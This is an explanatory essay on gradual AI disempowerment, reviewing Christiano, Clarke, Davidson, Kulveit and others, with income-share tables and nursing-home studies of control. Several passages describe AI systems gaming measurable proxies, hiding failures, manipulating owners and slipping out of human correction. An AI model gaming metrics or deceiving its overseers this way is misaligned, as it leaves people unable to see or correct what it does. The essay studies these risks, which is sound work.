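# Gradual disempowerment with material comfort left intact: would people notice?

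## The slow-failure story and the claim that hunger and death cannot be hidden

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, government and the long-run future as AI systems take over work and decisions that used to belong to people. It can happen without a coup, a war or any single malicious machine. Influence means the difference people's choices make to what large systems do, so a population can lose it while everyone stays alive, housed and entertained. BlueDot Impact's *gradual disempowerment summary*, an introduction to the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, opens with such a scene, set in 2040. Money is abundant, entertainment suits every whim, and AI companions make better conversation than anyone alive, but a visitor realises that he has no power to do anything in the world.

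A natural objection to stories like this is that people notice when their lives get worse, and they complain, vote, strike or riot until somebody does something about it. The strength of this objection depends on what gets worse. That is easiest to see in the story that most of the later argument goes back to, which was written several years before the Kulveit paper.

### Christiano's whimper story

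*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe if people fail at intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Christiano wanted to replace the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise. Part II concerns systems that seek influence for themselves, and it ends in sudden breakdown, "going out with a bang". Part I describes a slower failure that ends with a whimper, which raises the question of whether anybody would notice. In the comments, Christiano wrote that, at the median, he expected people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

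Part I distinguishes goals by whether success can be measured quickly. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many pitches and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to search for whatever will sway him. Both methods work because she soon finds out whether Bob voted for Alice. Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The friend has no quick measure of success, so she can't rely on trial and error. She has to understand what she is doing and why it would turn out well.

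Christiano gives five such pairs. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find the truth, making them feel less uncertain is easier to measure than adding to their knowledge, and reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. The other two pairs bear directly on comfort. Reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than a good life, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than effective control over resources. A woman whose shares double in value has more wealth on paper, but she has no more control over resources if the companies would do the same things whatever she wanted.

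Machine learning then widens the gap. Christiano describes much of it as trying many things and doing more of what works, so it speeds up progress on goals that can be scored quickly far more than on other goals. Institutions already favour what they can count, and machine learning strengthens that tendency. At present, people who think and talk about the future they want can still steer society. They could lose that influence even if their reasoning stays as good as it is now, because optimisation for easily measured goals improves every year and could eventually set the direction instead.

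People try to harness this power by building proxies, measurable stand-ins for the things they care about. At first, profit roughly tracks value to customers, and falling complaints roughly track safer streets. Later, the proxies stop tracking what people care about. Corporations raise profits by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces create a false sense of security, hide their failures and coerce the people who would have complained. Legislation wins support by seeming to help while it undermines the public's ability to perceive problems. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have.

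In the story, people recognise these failures, improve the proxies and impose restrictions against abuse, and for a while this is enough. If a police force cuts complaints by frightening complainants, for example, the city can add a survey of how safe residents feel. If the force then learns to make residents feel safe without making them safer, the city can add an auditor. But the systems multiply and grow more complex, until people can no longer check them by reasoning. The city then needs an automated auditor, which somebody has to train on something measurable, such as the number of discrepancies it reports. The story depends on this step, because correction itself now relies on trial and error and so also pursues an easily measured objective, perhaps over a longer timescale. Large attempts at reform eventually meet the combined opposition of millions of optimisers with simple goals.

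In Christiano's story, many people have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and populist movements push for reform, though with poor aim. A state that really slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites honestly disagree about whether things are going well, because the forces that take control away look like ordinary corporate lobbying, and because, in his words, "People really will be getting richer for a while." A consensus that the world has gone badly wrong may never form. One early reader, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, asked in the comments whether the post described a future catastrophe or current events.

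Some of the comfort in Part I is fake. People feel secure without being safe and believe they have an impact when they don't, and the systems optimise for the appearance of prosperity, among other goals. But some of the comfort is real, because people can buy more than they could before. Most of the debate about whether they would notice has concerned the fake comfort, though the real comfort is what challenges the strongest form of the objection.

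### The objection and the reply from figures

According to the detection objection, people would notice if their real circumstances got worse, and would correct course. Experience with earlier tools gives this some support. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum post by grue_slinky, gives the example of George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm for solving linear optimisation problems in the late 1940s. Dantzig used an IBM 701 computer to optimise his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever it came up with. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

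Optimizing a measurable goal produced an absurd menu, and common sense was enough for Dantzig to see the problem immediately. It helped that he could read the menu before anyone followed it. A system that already runs a supply chain or a police force acts before people can review its plans, so they have to judge it by the results.

Donald Hobson, in a comment under Christiano's post, imagines a case closer to that. An AI told to reduce crime rates makes the crime report forms longer, so reported crime falls. People quickly see the trick and patch it. The system would have to fail this way many times before it found a method that escaped notice, and Hobson expects those failures to slow deployment. He is probably right about the delay. But each patch removes only a trick that people can see, so repeated patching also leads the system towards tricks that nobody will notice or correct.

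The main reply to the detection objection is that people know less about their own circumstances at first hand than they suppose. An outcome is mediated if people know it mainly through reports, figures or advisers. The crime rate is mediated, and so is the value of a pension, which is a number on a statement until its owner draws on it. Health is partly mediated, since a patient with high blood pressure usually feels nothing and learns of it from a measurement. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) uses this to explain why attempts to take back influence might never get going. Reported security, healthcare statistics, life satisfaction and GDP will all look excellent because the AI systems optimise them, so anyone who suspects trouble will find good news in the data. Clarke, crediting Shahar Avin, adds that this also tilts the public argument towards those who think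 the world is fine, since they can cite clear measurements and their opponents may have only a vague sense that life is not as good as it could be.

Clarke's best real example is CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. He says it made cities much safer at first, but officers then began to omit or misreport crimes. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 per cent, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40 per cent. Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they are rough. Even if they are accurate, they are evidence only that people will exaggerate a real improvement, which is a much smaller deception than hiding a disaster.

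The inflation also came to light, and Clarke thinks this kind of discovery would be harder with AI, because outsiders can make at least some sense of human institutions, whereas machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah replied under Clarke's post that such systems are far more open to inspection than human brains. He argued that an institution need not become more opaque if AI replaces its staff one at a time, though it might if a single system replaced the whole institution. Clarke granted that the story fits the replacement of individual people better, but thought that competition could still push organisations towards designs that are harder to understand than human ones. How widely the reply from figures applies depends a good deal on which of them is right.

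It has a limit in any case. A shopkeeper whose robbery the precinct leaves out of its count still knows that somebody robbed him.

### The hard floor

A harm has a felt floor if, at some level of severity, the sufferer feels it directly, without any report or instrument. Blood pressure can rise unfelt for years before it causes a stroke, which the person feels within seconds. The hard-floor rejoinder is the claim that hunger, pain and bereavement have a felt floor that no statistic can disguise, so people would notice any grave decline. A mother who has no food for her family knows it even if the government reports a good harvest. If this is right, the reply from figures works for moderate declines but fails for the worst ones, which matter most.

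If a country's automated economy put its output into building ever more data centres while its people starved, a candidate who promised to feed people first ought to win an election by a landslide. Even if the media had already persuaded a tenth of the voters to prefer data centres to food, the other nine tenths could see what had happened to that tenth and would have every reason to protect themselves from the same persuasion. If the candidate still lost, something more than bad statistics must be to blame.

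Davidson (2025) gives a more general version in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the Kulveit paper. Davidson contrasts gradual disempowerment with AI takeover and AI-enabled coups. By the time those dangers are apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful actors will be pushing to bring them about. Because gradual disempowerment happens slowly, Davidson argues, people will understand it much better once it starts and can respond more effectively than they could today, with help from powerful AI so long as it is not severely misaligned. He concludes that this favours leaving the work until later. He then considers the most extreme case, in which everyone is absolutely disempowered, meaning that they have lost so much influence that they struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms. (Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this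 from relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks.) In the absolute case, Davidson writes, "the incentives of all humans to solve this will be extremely large."

Davidson makes a less dramatic version of the same argument about culture. Davidson argues that AI may well exploit psychological weaknesses, but that the people it exploits will visibly do badly and lose status and economic influence. People who choose culture that helps them flourish will visibly do well, and others, including later generations, will copy them. People can see this in their neighbours without needing statistics. But this correction only works if the damage is visible. If a man's AI companions keep him healthy, solvent and cheerful, his neighbours will see nothing wrong, even if he has stopped caring who governs him.

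### Four premises

The rejoinder can fail in several places, so it helps to have it in pieces.

1. A decline grave enough to be a catastrophe would bring hunger, pain or early death.
2. People know these things at first hand, whatever figures they read.
3. People who know would act.
4. They would still be able to act effectively.

If all four are true, people will correct course before a catastrophe has run to its end. The argument needs every one of them.

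Premise 2 should stand, although small rises in mortality can escape notice. A family knows that its grandmother has died, but not that she would have lived four years longer under a better health service. People learn of a small rise in mortality through statistics, as they do with GDP. But when famine reaches every street, no statistics can hide it. Christiano's own examples are consistent with this limit, since his systems fake safety, impact and prosperity but do not hide hunger from the people who are starving. Those people may still blame the wrong party for their hunger, as Christiano's populists might, and this affects whether their action does any good.

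Premise 3 is less secure in general than it is for the particular harms in question, because knowledge does not guarantee action. Clarke points to climate change, where the evidence has been clear for decades and individual electricity companies still do better in the short run by burning fossil fuels. He notes that five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying the European Union to water down climate legislation. But hunger today motivates people more than a warmer planet in forty years, and the rejoinder is about hunger. Denying premise 3 in that case requires supposing something much stranger, such as the possibility Vanessa Kosoy raised under Christiano's post that people would agree to "voluntary euthanasia", perhaps without understanding what it means.

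Premise 4 is more open to challenge. Christiano returned to the point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that once people have made some collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no other options and the system could clearly stop them. Over time they become unable to roll the changes back, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world don't want them to. Dependence can also prevent a reversal, even if no one resists it. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that electricity would make the long-run future worse. He expects that people would study how to modify the network and try to undermine the original research, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone would give electricity up.

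An argument from intact comfort challenges premise 1, the assumption that a loss this grave must sooner or later cause someone physical harm. If people lose their influence but stay well fed, premises 2, 3 and 4 can all be true and still be irrelevant, because there is no hunger for anyone to experience firsthand or for a candidate to campaign against.

The whimper story does not make that assumption safe. Christiano thought that, in the cases he had in mind, designers could probably build systems that actually avoid killing people, for example by having them act in ways that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and a viewer would need to grasp facts beyond human comprehension to see the problem.

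Clarke, who complained that nobody had said how bad the resulting world would be, sketched four possibilities, from worst to mildest. In the first, humans become vastly less powerful than AIs and slowly go extinct, as insects are doing now. In the second, medicine has cured disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. The third is better than today's world, but human values are only one force among many, and people can use 1 per cent of the "cosmic endowment", the resources of the wider universe. In the fourth, people keep correcting the proxies and lead fairly worthwhile lives, though they still miss part of that endowment. Clarke thought Christiano meant something like the third, but could not see why it should be the most likely. The extinction case is the only one to which Premise 1 clearly applies,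 and the world of virtual realities would have less disease than any society in history.

Davidson comes close to the same gap while making the best case he can for a view he doubts. He has a sceptic ask why the elites would not realise what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Part of his answer is that they are not going to die. The universe will go to waste by human standards, but "their selfish incentives here aren't strong". People who want to see what is going on can do so, while others deny that it is happening or that it is bad. When he considers whether everyone could die, he finds it harder to believe that people would not see it coming and try hard to coordinate. He concluded that the scenario was coherent but unlikely on the scale he had described. He is more confident that people would respond when their lives are at stake than when they are not, as one would expect if the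 argument depended on premise 1.

A defender of premise 1 could say that a comfortable loss of influence is no catastrophe, so nothing grave has escaped notice. That is a value claim, which evidence about what people notice can't settle. Or the defender could say that comfort cannot long outlast influence, so hunger eventually arrives. Carl Shulman leaned towards something like this in a comment on Christiano's post, where he called the intermediate scenarios unstable. But if hunger arrives only after people have lost the power to do anything about it, premise 4 is false even though premise 1 is true.

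## What people can lose while they grow richer

If premise 1 is false, people can suffer a grave loss without anyone going hungry, being hurt or dying early. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) look for such losses in the economy, culture and the state. For each, they describe relative disempowerment, which leaves people comfortable, and absolute disempowerment, which puts their basic needs or freedoms at risk.

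### The economy, culture and the state

According to Kulveit and colleagues, modern economies serve people largely because they depend on their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, she will need another source of income.

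In the relative case, people stay materially comfortable. They live on shares, government transfers or a universal basic income, and can buy more than before even as wages fall towards zero as a share of GDP. The economy looks healthy by the usual measures, but a growing part of its output goes to AI operations. Eventually, almost all economic activity might consist of building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no person understands or has any use for. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life drops below today's level.

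In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable even though the economy produces more than ever. Alternatively, firms let the supply chains that people depend on decay because other business is more profitable. Some things might stay cheap, such as engrossing virtual worlds and drugs that make it easy to feel good. Kulveit and colleagues also include an outcome in which people can no longer take part in economic decisions at any level and live like cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". These people are not hungry, so even absolute disempowerment doesn't guarantee the kind of suffering that the hard-floor rejoinder relies on.

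The relative case is milder still in culture. Kulveit and colleagues imagine human-oriented culture flourishing more than ever while becoming marginal, and compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art, share cultural knowledge through digital media and build stronger ties between tribes, yet their cultures have little influence in the modern states around them. Similarly, people might enjoy better songs, stories and lessons than any earlier generation, and spend their days with AI colleagues, therapists and partners, while having little influence on how culture as a whole changed.

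The comparison with Indigenous peoples fits the outcome of gradual disempowerment better than the process. Indigenous peoples lost their position through conquest, epidemics and the seizure of their land, and they could hardly have failed to notice. They can also see the dominant culture around them and learn from their elders what came before it. Their case is good evidence that a culture can be both lively and marginal, but it doesn't support the idea that people can become marginal without noticing.

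Kulveit and colleagues concede that the cultural outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry about what might follow. People are already vulnerable to hyper-engaging content, harmful ideologies and self-destructive customs, and if they can no longer steer their culture, they can't correct it when it becomes harmful. They may not need that ability for decades after they lose it. Absolute disempowerment would be worse. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. One that AI systems spread and maintain could do far more damage, because it would no longer need human followers to survive.

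A state that has handed administration, policing and justice to AI might look like an improvement. It could have less crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient services, and it would still hold elections. But politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is, and anyone who wants to review an official decision needs more AI to do it. Security forces that can predict unrest keep people safe but also end effective protest. In the most extreme version, the state treats people as a threat or an inconvenience to manage, under rules they can't follow without AI assistance. People there would notice their loss of power the first time they tried to do something the state didn't want, but in a milder version they might never have that experience.

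### How a share can vanish while income rises

It is easy to underestimate how quickly people's share of income can fall while they grow richer. Suppose that all income goes to people at first. Their income then grows by 3 per cent a year, while the whole economy, including whatever AI systems earn and spend for their own purposes, grows by 10 per cent. After *t* years, the human share is (1.03/1.10)^*t*. These rates are illustrative, and the last column shows a more extreme case, with the economy growing by 30 per cent a year.

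| Years | Human income (start = 1) | Human share, economy growing 10% a year | Human share, economy growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 52% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 27% | 0.95% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 14% | 0.09% |

Over the thirty years, the economy grows to about 17 times its original size at the lower rate and about 2,600 times at the higher one. The human share halves about every ten and a half years at the lower rate and every three years at the higher one. But a family's bank statements show only its own income, which has risen every year and is now 2.4 times what it was.

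People's share of income starts to matter when they want something that others also want. If people together had all the income, they could outbid anyone for a river valley they wanted to leave wild, but with 0.09 per cent of it, they face rivals who can spend more than a thousand times as much.

A relative loss could also begin to hurt when people compete for things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land keeps pace with an economy that grows by 10 per cent a year, a family whose income grows by 3 per cent a year can afford only 14 per cent as much land after thirty years as it could at the start. Coffee, films and medicine need not become scarce in this way, because an automated economy can make more of them. People can therefore have a falling share without feeling it only while they can get what they need without competing for things in fixed supply. Once they can't, their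 relative disempowerment starts to become absolute.

### Would the owners of capital keep their share?

The example assumes that human income grows more slowly than the economy. Davidson raises a strong objection to this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but points out that they own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income, which goes to human owners, who can have very capable AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of renting their hardware, leaving them nothing to save, because it is easy to make more hardware and run more AI workers on it. If they earn more than that, governments can tax over half of it and give the money to people.

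If Davidson is right, human income in the example would grow with the economy, by 10 or 30 per cent a year, and the human share would stay close to 100 per cent. He also sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own things, because an investor can stay competitive by letting his AI make as much money as possible for him without supervision.

One of the Kulveit paper's authors replied in the comments that buying a small piece of everything is a good way to keep up with a stable economy but is much harder when technology is changing which assets matter. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on capital or transfers need the state to keep supporting them. Davidson asked why this would be more true than it is today. Another commenter answered that someone who loses her savings but can still work doesn't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses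 her pension might.

As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone capital, paid for by taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then no longer need new redistribution every year, but they would still depend on the state to protect what they owned.

A critic said Davidson's argument about subsistence wages would equally prove that monkeys had nothing to fear from human domination of the economy, since humans would reproduce until they lived at subsistence. Davidson answered that no part of the human economy supplies monkeys with goods and services, whereas part of an AI economy would supply people. That reply is fair as long as people still have most of the money to spend, which is the point in dispute. The critic's other example, companies, is harder to dismiss. Companies also face competition, yet some earn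 more than their costs, invest the surplus and build lasting advantages. AI systems might do the same, and they could make themselves hard to tax by blurring the line between consumption and business spending.

Even income that nominally goes to people may do little to increase their influence. The Kulveit co-author gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say in these taxes and could use the revenue. The organisation still bears the King's title, but he no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent.

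Davidson's objection exposes a real gap in the economic story, which doesn't explain how AI systems would come to own or control so much. But it gives more reason to think humanity as a whole would keep its share than to think most people would keep theirs. Davidson says that only a small fraction of people would own enough capital to earn significant income, and he expects economic power to become highly concentrated. If a few million owners hold the fast-growing assets and everyone else lives on transfers that rise by 3 per cent a year, the table applies equally well to everyone else. They might notice their shrinking share sooner, though, because people compare themselves with rich neighbours more readily than with AI systems.

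### Influence, agency and control over the future

A share of income is only one of the things people call power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions are just as useful when nobody seizes it.

Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over you. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit, has legitimate power and doesn't disempower them. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a good daily life, with food and shelter, social connections and some meaning. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales imagines that they keep control of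 most of Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which people have no say.

In this report's terms, incapacitation is a loss of agency, and disenfranchisement is a loss of control over the future. Suppose a retired nurse in a rich, automated town takes up the cello, moves closer to her daughter and chooses her own friends. Her agency is intact and may be greater than ever. But she has lost influence, because her vote and her spending no longer affect how the hospital or the power grid runs. Whether she and her neighbours still have control over the future depends on whether they could replace the systems that run the town if they all agreed to try. She may not be able to tell from her daily life whether they could.

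A single voter may never have had much influence, since one vote almost never decides an election in a country with fifty million voters. This is part of the reason the loss of influence is hard to feel. People influence large systems mostly as a group. If all fifty million go from jointly choosing their government to choosing nothing, the country has changed enormously, yet each of them has lost something too small to notice. Losing agency is easier to notice because people use it all the time. For example, a man who isn't allowed to leave his flat finds out when he tries to go out.

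### Losses that nobody has to feel

People have leverage when withdrawing their work, taxes, custom or obedience would hurt others. Kulveit and colleagues think states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They contrast this with rentier states, which live on oil or other outside revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Leverage also protects people who never think about it. A government can't do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its police and army, and individual officers can refuse orders. A government with automated forces has neither problem. A commenter on Davidson's notes observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, but they also needed those citizens. Workers would not feel the loss when a general strike stopped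 being a threat, because they would not be on strike at the time.

People can keep formal authority after they lose effective control. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview for people choosing a career, gives the example of a company board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI systems had a far better strategy. The directors still have the right to overrule the AI, but they have learned not to. The Kulveit co-author thinks that people at the top of large institutions are often in this position already, and serve the institution more than they direct it.

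Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, his son James II lost the throne, and later monarchs gave up most of their remaining power with those examples in mind. This is a good objection to any account in which people never notice they are losing authority, because the first to lose it may well fight. But a king born into a ceremonial role has never had royal power to miss, and something similar could be true of citizens two generations after the last election that changed anything.

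People can also lose understanding of the systems they depend on. Most already understand very little, and few could explain how clean water reaches the tap. This does them no harm because someone at the water company knows how the supply works and can fix it. The loss becomes serious when nobody has that knowledge. 80,000 Hours imagines officials who realise they don't understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change them. Those officials would probably feel confused or frustrated, but only because they had tried to change something. A simple explanation would relieve their confusion even if it were false.

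People can also lose the ability to reverse a choice, and this loss can be even harder to notice. A city that hands its buses to AI can go back to human drivers as long as enough people can still drive a bus. Once too many of them have retired, the city loses that option, but passengers may not notice because the buses run as they did before.

When people's values change, so does how they judge the result. Economists usually take consumers' wants as given, but Kulveit's co-author argued that culture largely creates those wants, so whoever makes most of the culture also shapes demand. He added that shaping demand doesn't require wealth, since anonymous social-media accounts run by people with almost no economic power can sway some of the richest people. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that make culture and could use them as they liked. But many of those owners would be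 shareholders in companies that compete for attention, and people already produce plenty of clickbait without AI.

A more hopeful commenter thought that engagement has a ceiling. If people who favour human interests paid for only 1 per cent of AI-made content, that content could still be about as engaging as the other 99 per cent, and audiences might prefer it. If he is wrong and values drift anyway, many people will approve of the outcome, because they will judge it by the values they have acquired. They will have lost their say in how their values change, though the change itself may not be a loss. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

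Finally, people not yet born may lose prospects. Those alive today can worry about that loss, but they must rely on forecasts, much as they rely on reports to know the crime rate. The people who bear the loss won't feel it either if they grow up comfortable and have nothing to compare their lives with. 80,000 Hours concedes that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems run society expertly and people are happy.

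Other losses hurt almost at once. Someone who loses a job misses the pay, the routine and perhaps the sense that others need her. Someone who loses standing feels ashamed or envious, and someone who loses freedom of movement finds that she can't leave. Three questions separate these losses from those that are harder to notice. Does the loss produce a bodily or emotional signal? Does it happen during the life of the person who bears it? Can something else produce the signal that all is well, as a full stomach is normally a sign of having food? Experiments can test how much a loss of control hurts in itself, and the answers below assume only that people feel the loss when they try to do something and fail.

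| What people lose | Bodily or emotional signal? | Within the bearer's life? | Can the reassuring signal exist without the real thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Yes, within hours | Yes | Not for long: drugs can dull hunger, but the body still wastes away |
| A job | Yes, in most cases | Yes | In part: a stipend replaces the pay, and a pointless job might replace the routine |
| Standing among others | Yes: shame, envy, loneliness | Yes | Largely: AI companions can supply admiration |
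| Freedom of movement | Yes, for anyone who tries to leave | Yes | Hardly, once someone tries to leave |
| Share of resources | No, while income rises and needs don't depend on scarce things | Yes | Yes: a rising income feels like getting ahead |
| Leverage | No, until people try to use it or others start treating them worse | Usually | Yes: others may keep treating people well for different reasons |
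| Effective authority | Only if an order visibly fails | Usually | Yes: the title, the signature and the vote can all remain |
| Understanding | Only if someone tries to follow or change a decision | Yes | Yes: a false explanation can satisfy as well as a true one |
| Ability to reverse a choice | No, until someone tries | Often not: the need may arise after their death | Yes: an off switch that nobody has tested is just as comforting |
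| A say in how values change | Sometimes early on, and less as people adopt the new values | In part: the change may take generations | Yes: people tend to approve of the values they hold |
| Prospects of people not yet born | None today in those who will bear the loss | No, for anyone alive today | Yes: cheerful forecasts can reassure the living |

Some entries are debatable. A proud director might resent her empty title from the first day, and a devoted parent might grieve over her grandchildren's prospects more than over her own salary. But the broad pattern doesn't depend on how serious a loss is. Losing a job or the freedom to go out interrupts something a person does every day, while most of the less noticeable losses remove something she could have done but wasn't doing.

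### Why an unused power leaves no trace

Bales uses "power-to" for the capacity to do a broad range of things, citing the philosopher Peter Morriss among others. Morriss treated power as an ability and thought it was a mistake to confuse having an ability with using it. A strong swimmer still has the ability to swim while she is asleep in bed. Whether she has it depends on what would happen if she got into the water, and that can change while she stays in bed. Similarly, a tenant with a key in her pocket can lose the ability to open a door without noticing, because the landlord has changed the lock.

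Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Bales notes that domination requires only the ability to control someone illegitimately, even if that ability is never used. AIs could dominate people in this sense without ever giving an order. Bales thinks there is a strong case for expecting this if AIs become very capable and numerous and run crucial military and economic systems. People would not feel it happen, because the AIs would not yet have done anything to them.

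People can sometimes notice the loss of a power they weren't using. A union that could strike often gets a better pay offer without striking. If its members become easy to replace, the next offer will be worse, and they will see that they have lost leverage. People probably discover most losses of this sort through worse treatment. If a government keeps paying its citizens generously, out of habit or because its AI systems are instructed to, the citizens can lose leverage without the worse treatment that would have warned them.

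The political theorist Keith Dowding separates power from luck. Lucky people, in his sense, get what they want without having to make it happen, so their success doesn't show that they could have. Suppose AI systems run a town so well that they anticipate everything its residents ask for. The residents would be lucky and might also be powerful, but they couldn't tell from their own lives, because they would never want anything the systems refused. Even an election wouldn't show whether they had power unless a majority voted for something the systems would not have done anyway.

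According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence economies and states deliberately, through votes and purchases, but also without trying, because those systems need human work. They argue that the second kind of influence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen what happens without it.

### When prosperous people count as permanently disempowered

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, lists three outcomes that could count as existential: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. It defines disempowerment as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it. Under this definition, people may survive, and even prosper, throughout.

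Sienicki and Sienicki's definition depends on whether people can, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI. People don't have to supervise every action or understand every component. Even extensive delegation doesn't meet the definition on its own if people can still revise the arrangement, and neither does dependence or a temporary loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route to disempowerment in which each act of delegation is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken the institutions that let people challenge decisions. People could then keep their formal authority after losing effective influence.

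Two quantities help separate people's current influence from the risk of losing it permanently. *H* is how much effective influence people have now, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous AI process is under way. If people had handed over almost every decision but could easily take them back, *H* might be low and *Q* high. A society might also have a high *H* but a low *Q*, because people still ran most things but were about to give up their last way to take back control.

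Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way to measure *H* and set no threshold at which influence stops being meaningful, so readers can use the numbers to organise the question but not to answer it. They also leave open how influence is divided among people, which matters a great deal if Davidson is right that a few owners could keep most of it. But they are right to treat permanence as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Two towns could be equally rich and have equally little say in how their AI systems run things, while only one could still take back control. Daily life would be the same in both until somebody in each town tried to do so.

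## Does losing control hurt?

A defender of the hard-floor rejoinder can repair premise 1 by adding the distress of having no say over one's own life to its list of harms, which already includes hunger, pain and early death. If people feel that distress once their control falls below some minimum, a well-fed population would still suffer as it lost control, whatever the official figures were.

Psychologists, epidemiologists and economists have studied for fifty years whether control matters to people in its own right, and much of what they found supports the repair. But the repair also requires that people feel the harm without a researcher pointing it out, and that the harm comes from losing the kind of control that gradual disempowerment takes away.

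### Choices in a nursing home

Residents of a decent nursing home already live somewhat as scenarios of gradual disempowerment predict. They have food, warmth and medical care, but other people make most of their decisions. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they had so little to decide, and that more choice might reverse some of the damage.

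Langer and Rodin (1976) tested the effect of control on residents of two floors of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. The administrator told residents of the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, and gave them choices to make and a plant to look after. On the second floor she stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff looked after the plants. Residents of the fourth floor then improved significantly more than those on the second in alertness, active participation and general well-being. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness ratings rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second between a week before the administrator's talks and three weeks after them.

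Those averages cover only 45 people, about half the sample. A worse problem is that Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments to whole floors, with only one floor per treatment. A popular new nurse on the fourth floor or a quarrel on the second could have produced the same result.

The experiment owes much of its fame to the difference in deaths between the two groups. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died (15 per cent), against 13 of the 44 in the comparison group (30 per cent). The published test gave a *z* of 3.14, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but a correction cut it to 1.74 (*p* = 0.08). Green (2014), a psychologist who looked up the correction for a mailing list of psychology teachers, ran a chi-squared test on the same deaths and found no significant difference either. The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high in the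 comparison group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 6.7, so the extra responsibility might have saved many lives or done slight harm.

The correction called the result "only marginally significant", according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, an article in the trade magazine McKnight's. The article also repeats psychologist James Coyne's count of 848 citations of the study and six of the correction. Later experiments like it were also small. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, describes an experiment that divided 40 residents into three groups and put one group in charge of bird feeders. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared two groups of 14 residents.

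All these researchers gave people control, whereas the rejoinder is about losing it. The psychologist Richard Schulz came closer to testing that in *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976). He randomly assigned about 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, three of which were visited by students. Residents in the first group chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted, those in the second knew the timetable in advance but didn't set it, and those in the third never knew when a student would turn up. The fourth group had no visitors.

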